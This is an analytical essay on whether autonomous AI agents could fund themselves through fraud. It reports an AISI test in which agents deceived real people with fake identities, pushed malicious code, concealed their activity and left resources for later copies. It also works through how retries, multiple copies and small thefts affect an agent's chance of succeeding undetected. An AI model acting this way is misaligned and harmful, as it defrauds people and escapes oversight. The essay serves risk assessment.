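For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from the firm Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. A second trial with newer models and improved tools went better.

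Anthropic sells these models, so its report of a loss is more credible than a report of a profit would have been. Even a large profit would have been limited evidence that a rogue AI could make money on its own, because Anthropic provided the premises and most of the customers.

In the best-known claim of success, reported by Benavides and cited by Qu and colleagues, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents per post. This is one person's account of one week, and people whose agents earned nothing have less reason to publish the result.

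The $200 is also revenue, and Qu and colleagues don't give the agent's running costs. Running an agent all week at a dollar an hour would cost $168 and leave $32. At two dollars an hour, the agent would lose $136. The claim therefore suggests that an agent can bring in small sums, but not that it can meet the break-even condition.

Spending money is easier for an agent than earning it, because people are already building tools that let agents spend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Earlier tools mostly let an AI read and analyse data, but between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let it carry out transactions. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check whether the tools worked.

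### Deception during a security test

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether an AI will deceive people without being told to. It describes a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

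AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent other people messages and files to persuade them to run malicious code. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that AISI had never before seen an agent deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

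The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which members of the public cannot do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

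In August, AISI could not tell whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes follow-up studies, published by AISI and Anthropic on 23 October, that partly resolve this. Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and it often acknowledged that it might harm them. But its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, so it is hard to say what it believed.

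Anthropic also restarted the run from a point in the transcript and let several models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Each replay started partway through a run that had already led to an attack, so the 83 percent is not the chance of an attack in a new run. The gap between models still suggests that the situation alone did not cause the behaviour.

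The AISI test is better evidence about propensity than the ROME case because AISI controlled the test and reviewed all the runs. However, the agents were trying to finish a task, not make money. An agent that will deceive strangers to pass a test might also deceive them to pay for its server, but the agents had no opportunity to do that in this test.

The incident provides much less evidence of ability. The maintainer rejected the code, a member of the public was suspicious of another piece of code and opened it in a secure environment, and AISI found no resulting harm. Success depends partly on how the target reacts. People in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk to a partner, whereas this agent approached strangers who had reason to check what it sent them.

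A few failures don't show that the method never works, because a method that succeeded one time in ten would still fail on most attempts. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. But even a successful attempt would only have put malicious code on someone's computer, and the agent would still have needed to turn that into money.

### Reliability over many steps

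In the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in about two years. The tests are simplified and cover component skills separately. In real conditions, an AI would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

An agent is much less likely to complete a whole plan than any one stage of it. If a plan has four stages and an agent has a 60 percent chance of completing each, it has about a 13 percent chance of completing all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The chance could be higher if an agent that does well at one stage also tends to do well at the next, or if it can repeat a failed stage.

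The same calculation works for a long series of small steps:

chance of finishing = (1 − chance of a run-ending error at each step)^(number of steps)

If each of 100 steps has a 2 percent chance of an error that ends the run, about 13 percent of runs finish. The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the number of steps.

| Run-ending errors per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
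|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% finish | 13% finish | 0.004% finish |
| 1% | 82% finish | 37% finish | 0.7% finish |
| 0.1% | 98% finish | 90% finish | 61% finish |

Errors matter far less if the agent can notice them and try again. An agent that makes a mistake 2 percent of the time on each step, but can always repeat the step, will finish 100 steps after an average of about 102 attempts. With only one retry per step, about 96 percent of runs still finish.

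An agent committing fraud can recover from many errors by trying again. If a web page fails to load, it can reload the page, and if a clumsy message puts someone off, it can approach someone else. The model in Anthropic's shop gave customers the wrong account details. That error would be more serious in a fraud, because a second request might make the victim suspicious.

A frozen account can end an agent's run, because the agent may be unable to open another. The agent could also lose everything if a hosting company deleted its only copy, or if it sent all its cryptocurrency to the wrong address, since no bank can reverse the payment. Small errors can also lead to losses this large. When a victim becomes suspicious, the agent normally loses one payment, but if she reports the receiving account, it may lose all its payments.

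The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the steps are independent. Qu and colleagues give a reason to expect worse results: agents build on their own earlier output, so an early mistake can spread. An agent that misremembers what it told a victim in the first week may contradict itself for the rest of the month.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The hours a fraud takes are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. A better guide is probably how many times the agent risks something it cannot replace.

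### Running many copies

For an AI that can run many copies of itself, a low success rate would make fraud more expensive but would not prevent it. If 13 percent of runs finish, the AI needs between seven and eight runs on average for each success. At an assumed $50 per run, each success would cost about $380, far less than the average loss in a business email compromise. With 20 copies whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one finishes is about 94 percent.

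But copies that share an account or a supplier can fail together. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one event, such as the closure of a shared account, stops every copy. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds then falls to about 66 percent, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 70 percent. Separate accounts would reduce that risk, but the AI would have to find many more accounts.

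AISI's test showed how copies can help one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so they did not have to start from scratch. But shared resources are also easy to remove together, and AISI and GitHub, which hosted the project, later removed what the agents had left.

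When one copy of an AI agent fails to deceive someone, later copies can become less likely to succeed, because the failure may leave behind a warned victim, a police report and an account number that banks now recognise. Failures at most other tasks do less harm to later attempts. For example, a program that fails to solve a puzzle can try again with the puzzle unchanged.

### From first contact to spending the money

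The best-documented AI-enabled frauds, including the Arup theft, the Date Bait scam and the dating apps, all had human operators. No AI ran any of them from first contact to spending the proceeds. AISI wrote in August 2026 that there was no clear indication that activity like its agents' was happening outside tests.

An AI agent could have committed fraud without a human operator and without anyone recognising it. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would need to keep only $8,760 a year to run continuously. If it took that from a dozen people, their complaints would look like any others among the million that the FBI receives each year.

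A large fraud operation would be harder to miss than small thefts. Its payments would pass through exchanges and hosting companies, and if it used a company's model, the developer would have logs of its conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have already used such logs to uncover human scammers. If an AI ran an openly available model on rented servers, the developer would not have these logs, but the AI would still have to pay the hosting company. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no AI has supported itself for long through large-scale fraud, but only weak evidence that none has covered its costs with small thefts.
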